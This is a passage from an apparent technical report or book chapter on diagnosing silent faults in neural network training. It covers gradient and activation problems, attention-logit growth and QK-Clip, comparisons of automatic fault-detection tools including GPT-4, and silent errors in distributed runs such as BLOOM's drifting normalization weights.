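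Gradients explode when the factors in the chain rule are larger than 1. With ReLU units and weights of 1.5, ten layers multiply the gradient by 58 and fifty layers by more than 600 million. The loss then jumps or becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Dietz and colleagues suggest switching Comgra to gradients and looking for the rightmost abnormal tensor in the dependency graph, which is the one nearest the loss, where the backward pass begins.

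A corrupted training example can also produce a huge gradient, but only in the batch that contains it. A slow rise in gradient size may be normal. In Schneider and colleagues' image classifier, the gradient grew during successful training, whereas in two simpler problems it shrank towards zero, as theory predicts. A common response to huge gradients is gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. If the limit is 1 and the gradient's size is 50, the program multiplies the whole gradient by 0.02. Clipping prevents one bad step from ruining the weights, but it doesn't fix whatever made the gradient so large.

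### Dead ReLUs

A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training input, like the second hidden unit in the small network at the start. A single oversized update can kill a unit by making its bias very negative. The unit's weights then receive no gradient, so it can't recover unless changes in earlier layers push its input above zero again.

A dead unit's activation is exactly zero for every example, but one batch isn't enough to establish this. A healthy unit that responds to one input in 1,000 outputs only zeros in 88% of batches of 128. Over 10,000 inputs, it would almost certainly respond at least once. Training data can also be too narrow, as it was for that second hidden unit.

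A few dead units waste some capacity but usually do little harm. If many die, the engineer can lower the learning rate, give the dead units new random weights, or switch to a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

### Badly scaled inputs and wrong step sizes

Many image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while networks usually expect values from 0 to 1. A first-layer weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so unscaled images make the gradient much larger. The usual learning rate may then be far too high, and the code raises no error.

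Schneider and colleagues compared raw and correctly scaled CIFAR-10 images. The images looked identical on screen because the plotting software adjusts brightness automatically, but their gradient histograms were very different. Cockpit's histogram covers roughly −1 to 1 by default, so that abnormally large gradients stand out. The effect was weaker but still present with a much larger network on ImageNet.

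Summing the loss over a batch of 128 instead of averaging it also widens the histogram, because it makes every gradient 128 times as large. Printing the smallest and largest values in an input batch shows whether unscaled inputs are the cause instead. If they are, dividing them by 255 or rescaling each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 fixes the problem.

A wrong learning rate can be harder to see. Suppose the loss is w² and training starts at w = 1, where the gradient is 2. A learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 0.98, and a learning rate of 0.99 moves it to −0.98. Both give a loss of about 0.96, and the losses stay identical at every later step. But the first run approaches the minimum slowly while the second overshoots it at every step, so the first needs a higher learning rate and the second a lower one.

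Cockpit distinguishes the two runs with a quantity called alpha, which it estimates from the losses and gradients at both ends of each step. Alpha is −1 if the step goes nowhere, 0 if it reaches the valley floor and 1 if it lands at the same height on the other side. The first run has an alpha of −0.98 and the second 0.98. In the four problems that Schneider and colleagues tested, all the good runs overshot the floor somewhat, which suggests that 0 isn't the best target. The best value differed between problems, so an engineer can't set the learning rate from alpha alone.

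In these demonstrations, the tool's developers knew what was wrong in each network. The faults were visible in the plots, but the demonstrations don't measure how often a tool would reveal a fault its user didn't already know about. Schneider and colleagues say that a larger user study could provide further evidence.

### What Cockpit costs to run

Cockpit has three configurations. "Economy" covers gradient histograms, update sizes and other quantities that need only gradients. "Business" adds measures of curvature, and "full" adds the quantities that take the most computation, including the curvature in the steepest direction. Schneider and colleagues considered doubling the training time acceptable.

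On the small CIFAR-10 classifier, the economy configuration could run at every step and stay well below that limit, while business added 140% to training time at every step. The full configuration caused no major slowdown if it ran once every 64 steps, or about five times per epoch. All three added almost nothing when they ran once per epoch. On ResNet-50, a much larger image network, economy stayed within the limit when it ran every fourth step, but the full configuration's overhead was almost prohibitive. ResNet-50's batch normalization had to be removed for this test because it mixes information between examples and leaves no separate gradient for each one.

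Cockpit also uses extra memory because it needs a gradient for every example, not just the batch average. For a batch of 128, the per-example gradients take 437 MB in the small classifier, whose weights take 3.4 MB. Cockpit uses hooks to summarise each layer's gradients during the backward pass and then discard them, which reduces the theoretical peak to 288 MB.

### Collapsing outputs and steadily growing values

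Some faults are easier to see by comparing the examples within a batch. Suppose a network's outputs for four inputs are 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. If they all become 0.5, the network is now ignoring its input. The average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0. Dietz and colleagues recommend checking the variance of any tensor over the batch, since a drop may mean this kind of collapse.

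The variance also falls when the inputs in a batch are very similar, and early in training many networks give nearly the same output for every input. A collapse that persists with varied inputs is more serious. The engineer can look for the first layer where the variance disappears. The cause could be a layer of dead units or code that averages over the examples by mistake. Sometimes the loss itself rewards a constant output. For example, if the loss only requires two views of an object to have the same representation, a network can satisfy it by giving every object the same one. The repair is to add a loss term that pushes the representations of different objects apart.

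Steadily rising variance suggests that the gradients always push a tensor in the same direction, making its values increasingly extreme. Dietz and colleagues consider this less catastrophic than collapse but much harder to notice, because the network still works, only less efficiently. Checking variance alone can miss this, because a value that grows equally for every example changes only the mean.

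Activations normally grow as a network learns, so growth matters mainly when it continues after the loss has levelled off or when it builds up from layer to layer. *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' training report for a language model with 314 billion parameters, describes the second pattern. The model multiplies each component's output by learned factors, originally between 0 and 2, before adding it to four parallel residual streams. Factors above 1 amplified the outputs repeatedly, and large outliers accumulated with depth. The developers gradually lowered the upper limit from 2 to 1 during training, which kept the original behaviour early on and limited the outliers later without cutting off any activations directly. In simpler networks, engineers often limit activation growth with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

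### Branches with unequal gradients

Suppose tensor A feeds two branches, B and C, and the average gradient on B is 100 times as large as that on C. A's gradient is the sum of the gradients from both branches. If B contributes 1 and C contributes −0.01, the sum is 0.99, so B almost entirely determines how A changes. Dietz and colleagues point out that C still learns, but more slowly than it could, so this is another fault that slows training without breaking the network.

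C may also have a small gradient because it has already learned its task. Many optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, make gradient sizes harder to interpret. Adam, for example, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. Weights that belong only to C can then learn at a normal pace, but B's gradient still dominates the updates to the shared weights in A. Multiplying C's part of the loss by a larger factor can test whether this imbalance matters. If C improves and B doesn't get worse, the imbalance was holding C back, and the larger factor also corrects it.

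### Tracing an outlier to its source

NaNs are easy to trace because almost any calculation with a NaN gives another NaN. A very large but valid number is harder to trace, since nothing marks the point where it became abnormal. To find that point, Dietz and colleagues pick the example with the strange value, step backwards through Comgra's dependency graph, and compare the example with the rest of the batch at every tensor.

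The following invented case uses a batch of 128 examples and summarizes each tensor with one number per example, such as the mean absolute value of that example's entries.

| Tensor | Batch mean | Standard deviation | Suspect example | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 10 standard deviations |
| Layer 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Layer 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 8 |
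| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Input | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.6 |

The largest value is in the output, but the example first becomes unusual at layer 2, so the calculation between layers 1 and 2 is the place to look. It might, for instance, divide by a number close to zero. If the example had already been unusual at the input, the data would be the first thing to check.

Small batches weaken this method because the outlier raises the standard deviation it is compared with. In a batch of 16, no example can be more than 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. The first unusual tensor is the most likely source of the problem, but it may not be the actual one. The engineer can test this by replacing the example's layer 2 activations with ordinary ones and checking whether the output returns to normal.

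### Growing attention logits

Language models are prone to a particular kind of steady growth inside their attention heads. A head scores each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. These scores are called attention logits and are separate from the logits for the model's output. Each one is

attention logit = (query · key) / √d

where the query is a vector computed from the current token, the key is a vector computed from the token it might attend to, and d is the number of entries in each. Learned weights produce both vectors. If the query weights and the key weights both double, the logit quadruples.

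Large logits make attention nearly all-or-nothing. With logits of 100 and 0, the second token gets a weight of about 10⁻⁴³. As with a saturated unit, almost no gradient then reaches the query and key weights. But if two large logits are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can switch the head's attention from one token to the other, and the gradient suddenly becomes very large. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) lists gradient spikes among the consequences of exploding logits. Rounding can add to the problem, because bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. A program that stores logits in this format can't distinguish 1,000 from 1,001.

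Monitoring this growth takes only one number per head, the largest attention logit in the batch. *Kimi K2* (2025), the training report for a trillion-parameter language model, calls it the max logit. The model has 61 layers of 64 heads, so each step produces 3,904 max logits, far fewer numbers than the full attention patterns contain. The attention code already computes these maximums during the forward pass.

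Before training the full model, the Kimi team trained one with 53 billion parameters and saw its max logits quickly pass 1,000. According to the team, values this high usually make training unstable, including sharp jumps in the loss and sometimes complete failure. They used the Muon optimiser, which makes each update about equally strong in every direction of a weight matrix, and saw the problem less often with the more common AdamW. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) also attributes Muon's instability to this equalising step.

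One remedy is query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. If each vector has d entries with a root mean square of 1, the logit can't exceed √d, or about 11 when d is 128, although learned gains can raise this limit. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* found no explosion in a 160-million-parameter model that used Muon and this normalisation, but a model that small might have been stable anyway.

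Kimi K2 couldn't use query-key normalisation because the model stores keys in compressed form to save memory and never fully reconstructs them when generating text. Another option, soft-capping, passes the attention logits through a function that flattens out at a chosen limit. The Kimi team rejected it because the query-key products can still grow without bound before the cap applies.

The team's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. After each update, it compares every head's max logit with a threshold. If the threshold is 100 and a head has reached 400, the ratio is 0.25, so QK-Clip multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √0.25 = 0.5, which brings the logit back to 100. It leaves heads below the threshold unchanged, since usually only a few heads have exploding logits. All heads share some of Kimi K2's key weights, so QK-Clip leaves those unchanged too and multiplies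 the matching query weights by the full 0.25.

With a clipping threshold of 100, Kimi K2's max logits rose to the limit, stayed there for about 30% of training and then fell on their own. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The evidence that clipping was responsible is good but indirect, because the run whose logits exploded and the full run used models of very different sizes. Other developers can now use the method in the Megatron Core training software, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes.

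Liu and colleagues object that logit clipping has to be adapted to each architecture and does nothing for the rest of the network. They instead change Muon to limit only the strongest directions of an update, rather than making all directions equally strong. In their tests, this version remained stable in settings where existing versions of Muon failed, and it performed about as well as those versions when they were well tuned.

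High attention logits are not always a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded Kimi K2's clipping threshold of 100, and all of them attend strongly to attention sinks. During further training with three different optimisers, the maximum stayed within 1% of its original value, so clipping was unnecessary. That training barely changed the query and key weights, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch. It suggests that a monitor for an existing model should compare each head with its own earlier values, because a fixed limit of 100 would have raised an alarm at the first step.

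## How many training bugs do automatic checks find?

Engineers find the faults in the previous section only if they look at the right plot and judge it correctly. Automatic checks replace that judgement with a fixed rule or a trained classifier. The best of them detect most of the silent bugs that researchers inject into working models, but these checks don't cover the many real bugs that occur outside the model.

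### How a training monitor works

A training monitor records internal values while a network trains and raises an alarm when one of them breaks a rule. To use DeepLocalize, an early example, an engineer adds a callback, a function that the training framework calls at set moments, such as after every epoch. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the callback collects losses, weights, gradients and activations, and how DeepLocalize compares them with a list of known symptoms. If it finds a match, DeepLocalize reports the type of error, the layer, the pass (forward or backward) and the iteration at which training stopped.

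DeepDiagnosis extends the list to about ten symptoms, including saturated activations, dead units and vanishing gradients, and suggests a repair for many of them. AutoTrainer makes the repair itself. It monitors training for vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dying ReLUs, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. When it detects one of these problems, it tries its built-in remedies in order, training a little longer after each to check whether the symptom has gone.

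*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) presents TheDeepChecker, a debugging tool for TensorFlow. Before training, it checks the input data, the initial weights and the initial loss. For example, an untrained classifier with ten classes should give each class a probability of about 10%, so its cross-entropy loss should be close to −ln 0.1, or 2.3. TheDeepChecker then tests whether the network can fit a single batch, and finally monitors the full training run. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried it on injected faults and on 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. They report that it detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies its rules to training logs, and that it covered more kinds of bug.

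A rule that sounds simple can need several exceptions. One symptom on DeepDiagnosis's list is a weight that never changes. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, gives a full version of this rule for PyTorch:

1. Save a copy of every trainable parameter.
2. Run one batch and make one update with the user's own optimiser.
3. Compare each parameter with its copy. If it changed, it passes.
4. If it didn't change and its gradient was exactly zero, give a warning.
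5. If it didn't change although its gradient was not zero, report a failure.

Step 5 catches a common mistake, in which an engineer creates the optimiser and then replaces the network's last layer to suit a new task. The optimiser still holds the old layer's weights, so the new layer receives gradients but never learns. Step 4 gives only a warning because some working networks start with certain layers set to zero, which blocks the gradient to other layers at first. Gwardys later had to make step 5 less strict as well, because some gradients in the image model EdgeNeXt were so small that rounding cancelled the update, and the check reported a bug that didn't exist.

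The rule would also miss the dead unit in the two-unit network, because PyTorch stores all of a layer's weights as one parameter and the other unit's weight in that layer does change.

### Training a classifier on broken programs

DeepFD's developers trained classifiers to recognise faulty training instead of writing the rules by hand. According to Humbatova and colleagues, they took correct programs and put up to five faults into each. The faults were a wrong loss function, optimiser, learning rate or activation function, or too few epochs. They trained all the programs, recorded internal values much as the monitors do, and reduced each run to 160 statistics. They then trained three standard classifiers to predict the faults from these statistics. DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three predicts, but it can't report kinds of fault that were not in its training set.

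The approach depends on faulty runs looking different from healthy ones across many programs. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tested this on 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty, generated from 59 Stack Overflow programs. Each faulty run contains one of 27 kinds of code change, and Jahan kept a change only if it clearly affected accuracy over 15 retrainings. The logs contain loss, accuracy and 26 internal and hardware measurements per epoch. Jahan then tested whether a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could recognise faulty runs of programs that were not in its training data.

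The random forest scored 0.825 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faults found). This is only slightly higher than the 0.818 scored by a classifier that calls every run faulty, which finds every fault and is right 69% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and healthy runs, is a fairer measure here. The random forest scored 0.568 on it, and guessing gives 0.5.

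The classifiers identified faults in the weights, such as bad initialisation, with an F1 of 0.70, but F1 was 0.08 for faults in the optimiser and zero for faults in activation functions. Jahan did not tune the classifiers, so a better method might get better results from the same data. Summaries of the whole run worked better than values from the last epoch alone, which supports recording throughout training. Even so, the results suggest that general statistics transfer poorly from one program to another, perhaps because a gradient size that is normal in one network can indicate a fault in another.

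### Four tools and GPT-4 on the same faults

Developers usually test a fault finder on faults they chose themselves. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) ran four existing tools and the language model GPT-4 on the same 22 faulty programs. Thirteen contained one injected fault each, in networks that classify handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images or Reuters news stories. The other nine were real programs from Stack Overflow, with one to five faults each.

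The tools had to identify the specific faults, not just detect a problem. If a program has a wrong learning rate, loss function and activation function, and a tool reports the loss function and the batch size, its recall is 1/3 and its precision is 1/2. The table gives averages over the 22 programs. NeuraLint applies 23 rules to the program's structure without running it, and UMLAUT combines such rules with monitoring.

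| Tool | What it examines | Recall | Precision | Recall with equivalent fixes | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Values from 20 training runs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 278 |
| NeuraLint | Program | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 9 |
| UMLAUT | Program and one training run | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 41 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Values from one training run | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Program | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 15 |

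DeepDiagnosis identified a correct fault in only 4 of the 22 programs. But comparing a tool's answer with a single known fix can be unfair, since an engineer might fix slow learning either by raising the learning rate or by training for more epochs. Kim and colleagues therefore searched for other fixes. Starting from the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each version ten times, and kept the versions that performed at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each injected fault and 28 for each real one. Counting these alternatives as correct raised DeepFD's recall from 0.31 to 0.61. The higher figure is lenient, because the scoring compares each tool's answer with whichever fix resembles it most.

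The original scores look weak beside those of a hypothetical tool that ignores the program and always reports the five faults DeepFD can detect: the learning rate, the number of epochs, the activation function, the loss function and the optimiser. On the 22 programs, with only the known fixes counted, this fixed list would have an average recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.24. That is twice DeepFD's recall, at about the precision of NeuraLint, the most precise of the four tools. A tool that inspects the network ought to beat a fixed list, even though two things raise this list's scores. DeepFD's developers chose the five faults because they were frequent in their own collection, which is also the source of the nine real programs. The list, like DeepFD, also gets credit for finding a wrong activation function without identifying the layer.

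Automatic repair did no better. Kim and colleagues compared AutoTrainer with random search, which tries settings at random, on a benchmark of 30 faults that included these 22. Random search significantly improved 17 of the faulty models and AutoTrainer improved 10, partly because AutoTrainer can't handle networks that predict a quantity instead of a class.

### What GPT-4's score shows

GPT-4 received the program's code, usually with the name of the dataset and the task, and a general hint about the kinds of fault that occur. It received no activations, gradients or loss curves, so its score is not evidence that a language model can interpret internal values. The score shows that reading the code was a better way to find these faults than applying the existing rules to recorded values. All 22 faults were poor choices of settings visible in the code, and Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-4's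 success to this. A problem such as attention logits growing slowly over weeks of training would not be visible in the code.

The score also depends heavily on the injected faults. GPT-4 found all 13, whereas the fixed list would find 7. On the nine real programs, the fixed list would have higher recall than GPT-4 (0.81 versus 0.62) and the same precision (0.42).

GPT-4's training data may have included some of the material. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the Stack Overflow programs were public, but argue that the injected faults can't have been in the training data. However, they took those faults from the public replication package of DeepCrime, a fault-injection tool, which weakens their argument.

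GPT-4 may not have needed to see the faulty programs. Digits, CIFAR-10 and Reuters news are standard exercises, and good settings for them are easy to find online. When the team asked GPT-4 to repair the programs, its versions of the Reuters classifier averaged 81% accuracy for all seven faults, and its versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 68% for all three. In a preliminary test, telling GPT-4 where the fault was hardly changed its repairs. This is what one would expect if it remembered good settings for each task and wrote them out regardless of the fault. Those settings would still be useful to an engineer, but they don't identify the fault, and this approach would help less with a new problem. On the one real program that predicted a quantity, GPT-4's recall was 0.10.

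GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models would probably score higher on the same programs, but the benchmark and its answers are now public too, so those models are more likely to have been trained on them.

### Checking a model before training starts

torchtest2 avoids long training runs altogether. It applies 18 checks to a PyTorch model and a single batch, including the parameter rule above, and then restores the model to its earlier state. The median time for all the checks is one second.

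Gwardys developed and tuned torchtest2 on 103 healthy models from popular collections, into which he injected 17 kinds of silent bug. He then froze the code and tested it on 191 models from families not used in development, injecting 15 of the 17 kinds. An alarm counted as a detection only if the healthy version of the same model triggered none. Torchtest2 detected 78% of the 2,561 faulty models. A training monitor that ran for 100 steps detected 48%, and the popular check that a network can overfit one batch detected 22%.

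The overall figures depend on which bugs went into the test, because the two tools differ greatly from one kind to the next:

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 94% | 87% |
| Layer defined but never used | 94% | 87% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% |
| Attention mask ignored | 84% | 0% |
| Examples in a batch mixed together | 61% | 2% |
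| Supposedly frozen layer still trains | 94% | 0% |
| Initial weights ten times too large | 16% | 29% |

A monitor checks for signs that learning has failed, so it can miss a network that ignores its attention mask (the input that marks padding) but still learns. A test set with more exploding gradients and fewer ignored masks would favour the monitor. torchtest2 flags vanishing gradients only when they are so small that rounding cancels the update. It gave no warning for one sigmoid network in which the gradients in the first and last layers differed by a factor of 1,000.

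Gwardys also wrote the monitor used in this comparison. AutoTrainer and DeepDiagnosis run on Keras, not PyTorch, so he wrote new code to detect the same symptoms and chose the thresholds himself. The 48% therefore applies to his version, and the original tools might do better or worse.

### A bug in a published model

Some of torchtest2's alarms on models presumed healthy pointed to real bugs. One of its checks replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. They should, because a classifier's output for one image shouldn't depend on the other images in the batch. GCViT, an image transformer in the widely used timm library, failed this check.

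GCViT cuts each image into windows, and each window uses a query vector computed from the whole image. Suppose a batch holds images A and B, with two windows each. The windows are in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the queries in the order A, B, A, B. The second window of A therefore used B's query, and the first window of B used A's.

Gwardys confirmed the fault by running each image alone and then in a batch of four. GCViT's logits, which had an average size of 0.21, changed by up to 0.01. An ordinary vision transformer's logits changed by no more than 0.0000001. Replacing one function so that the queries came in the right order reduced the change in GCViT's logits to 0.0000003. The bug was not visible in the loss and accuracy curves, because the model could still learn to classify images with some of its queries mixed up.

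### How many alarms are right

A detection rate says little about whether to believe an alarm, because that also depends on how common bugs are. Without the comparison to a healthy version, which an engineer doesn't have, the monitor in Gwardys's test flagged 61% of the faulty models and 13% of the healthy ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models an engineer checks are faulty:

- The monitor flags 61% of the 20 faulty models, or about 12.
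- It flags 13% of the 80 healthy models, or about 10.
- About 12 of its 22 alarms are right, or 54%.

If only 5 models in 100 are faulty, 20% of the alarms are correct. torchtest2 reported a failure on 83% of the faulty models and 6% of the healthy ones, so 78% of its failure reports would be correct if 20 models in 100 were faulty, and 42% if 5 in 100 were. It also gives warnings, which are less serious than failures, and 23% of the healthy models received at least one warning or failure.

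Some of these "false" alarms were correct. Across three random seeds, 14 of the 191 healthy models failed a check. Gwardys examined the findings and judged that eight were true, five were mistakes and one came from the way he had shrunk the model for testing. The correct alarms included those for three Hugging Face models (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) whose outputs didn't depend on the attention mask, so padding could change their predictions. Gwardys suggests comparing each report with the previous one, since a warning that appears after a code change is more informative than one that was always there.

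### Are injected bugs like real ones?

Injected faults are convenient because the researcher knows what they are, but they are simpler than real faults. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, each injected fault was a single change, while the real programs averaged 2.7 faults each. The team also discarded injected faults that hurt performance too little or too much. Jahan warns that the faults in Deep4ge may not represent natural ones, and that nobody checked its "correct" programs beyond confirming that they ran and trained.

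Collections of real bugs also have problems. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examines 305 supposedly real faults from five collections, including those used to evaluate DeepLocalize and DeepFD. The team checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic rather than just random numbers. Only 47 faults (15%) met all four conditions. The team then dropped the conditions on data for errors in array shapes, where the data matter less, and reproduced 49 of the 90 faults they tried.

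This study couldn't include some other evaluations. AutoTrainer's developers tested it on 495 models but didn't say where each one came from, and DeepDiagnosis's developers didn't release the faulty and corrected code. A high score on one of these collections is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find the bugs engineers actually make.

Gwardys used two outside sources of real bugs to see how many his checks could detect. The first was a set of 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen of them crash the program, so they are obvious without a tool, and six are questions rather than bugs. Of the nine remaining silent bugs, the checks could detect three, and torchtest2 flagged all three. The monitor flagged two, but it also flagged the corrected version of one of them. The six silent bugs that the checks could not detect included a running loss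 that the program never reset and a data pipeline that shuffled inputs and labels separately.

The second source was 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, a tool that learns its rules from correct training runs. Again, only three were of a kind the checks could detect. Gwardys could recreate two of them, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both, while the monitor missed them. Most of the other 15 came from code or hardware around the model, such as faulty data transfers between GPUs, compiler errors and mistakes in splitting the training across machines.

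## How are silent errors found in large distributed training runs?

A large language model trains on hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once. The code that divides the work among them can introduce errors that the checks in the previous section miss, because those checks cover only one model on one machine. Two newer tools find such errors. TrainCheck learns rules from training runs that work and checks whether later runs follow them. TTrace repeats one training step on a single GPU and compares its intermediate values with those from the distributed run.

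### Splitting a model across GPUs

BigScience trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the model's weights alone fill 329 GB, and each GPU had 80 GB of memory. Training also needs memory for gradients, activations and optimiser states. BigScience reports that one copy of the model took up 48 GPUs, so the 384 GPUs held eight copies.

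The BLOOM team combined three ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model its own part of the batch, and the copies pool their gradients at every step so they all make the same update. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer's weight matrix across GPUs.

Tensor parallelism can split the small network with two hidden units across two GPUs. One GPU holds the first unit, with its weights of 0.5 and 3, and the other holds the second unit, with its weights of −1 and 1. For the input 2, the first GPU computes 3 and the second computes 0. They add their results to get the usual output of 3.

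The learned gains in layer normalization make up less than 1% of a transformer's weights, too few to be worth splitting, so each GPU in a tensor-parallel group keeps a full copy. The copies start equal and should receive equal updates, so they should stay equal throughout training. Suppose two GPUs each hold a gain of 1, the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. Both copies should become 0.98. If gradient clipping halves the gradient on the first GPU only, its copy becomes 0.99 instead. The program raises no error, and the gap can widen at every later step.

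### The BLOOM-176B error

BLOOM had this fault. Hugging Face recalls that the developer of its optimiser, BF16Optimizer, wrote the code at the last moment before training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025), which introduces TrainCheck, explains that the code clipped the gradients of unsplit layers on the first GPU only, so the normalization weights drifted apart across GPUs while the loss and accuracy looked normal.

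The BLOOM team would normally have discovered the drift only when merging the pieces of the model into one file, either at the end of training or to change how the GPUs shared the work. By luck, it noticed the drift earlier, after ten days, while investigating another error. The paper's introduction says that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, while its case study says that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine days, in addition to the ten days before detection. Hugging Face's account of the training doesn't mention the drift and calls the run "surprisingly smooth".

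Merging does harm because each GPU's share of the large matrices has trained alongside its own copy of the gains, and the merged model can't keep every copy. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues measured the harm by reproducing the bug in a small language model. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000. They didn't have the resources to train for longer, so the harm from leaving the bug in a model of BLOOM's size is unknown.

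### Where silent errors come from

The same team collected 88 silent training errors from GitHub, discussion forums and two industrial reports. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, compilers 8%, and other factors 4%. The team kept only well-documented cases with a known cause, so these percentages exclude unexplained errors.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in three frameworks, including DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, which were both used to train BLOOM. Wrong results without a crash were among the three most common symptoms. Some causes, such as faulty communication between GPUs, don't arise in training on a single GPU. Nearly half of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer, which suggests that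 finding the bug is often harder than repairing it.

Even a problem that shows up in the loss can go unnoticed. During the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, a developer took seven days to notice that the loss had stopped improving. Jiang and Huang (2026) argue in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that engineers still rely on coarse, noisy signals that they sample only occasionally. Both helped develop TrainCheck, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the BLOOM and BloombergGPT cases fit their description.

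### Learning rules from runs that work

TrainCheck starts by recording programs that train correctly, such as a framework's official examples. It wraps the framework's functions to log each call, and tracks the model and the optimiser. Storing every weight would take too much space, so it stores a hash of each tensor, a short value that changes if any number in the tensor changes.

It then looks for five kinds of regularity. For example, two tensors may always have the same value, one event may always happen during another, or certain calls may always come in the same order. From these it can derive rules such as "an optimiser step must change the model's weights" and "the program must clear the old gradients before it computes new ones".

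The difficult part is working out when a rule applies. In one recorded run, 38 pairs of parameters broke the candidate rule "two parameters are equal" for every pair that obeyed it, because tensor parallelism splits most of the large layers. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck compares the pairs that obey the rule with the pairs that break it and searches for conditions that separate them. If it finds none, it drops the rule. In a simplified version of the BLOOM case, the parameters in the equal pair were marked as unsplit and came from different GPUs in the tensor-parallel group. None of the unequal pairs had both properties, so these became the rule's precondition. TrainCheck ignored the fact that all the parameters were stored on GPUs, because this didn't distinguish the equal pair from the others.

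From a run on two GPUs, TrainCheck inferred the rule that unsplit parameters must be identical across a tensor-parallel group, even though the example program used a different optimiser from BLOOM's. When the team reproduced the BLOOM bug, clipping began in the second iteration and TrainCheck flagged the error in the third. It can catch the error this early because it checks for exact equality, so a difference of 0.00000001 in a single number breaks the rule. Its report also showed that only unsplit parameters were affected, which pointed the developers to the way the optimiser handled normalization.

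Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested TrainCheck on reproductions of 20 real silent errors. It detected 18, each within one iteration of the fault first taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size for spikes, stalls or outliers together found two errors, both in runs where the model had stopped learning. A tensor shape checker found one. torchtest2, from the previous section, has checks for only three of the errors published with TrainCheck.

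TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the program miscalculated the number of training steps and stopped training early. TrainCheck missed this because it doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, since tracking them would slow the program down too much. In the other, a bug corrupted some weights as the program saved them. TrainCheck missed this because the training itself was correct and the tool doesn't examine variables that exist only inside a function.

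TrainCheck's 18 detections depended on having suitable examples to learn from. In a repeat test on the errors it could detect, this time with randomly chosen examples, TrainCheck caught 91% on average after learning from two runs of the same program with other settings, and 76% after learning from five general tutorials. One error involved a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a layer, so a random selection usually left it out.

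On 63 healthy programs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned rules from five or six programs, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three. If these rates are shares of the rules checked, they could still mean many false alarms. Six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so a 2% rate would produce up to 60. The team recommends checking only about 100 important rules. In one real case, with rules learned from a single program, 48 of 100 reported violations were irrelevant, including 26 alerts that the model never used ReLU. The team found the irrelevant ones easy to dismiss because they clustered around a few functions.

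Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%. Training very small models took up to 1.6 times as long, because recording is a larger share of each short step.

### Telling a bug from rounding error

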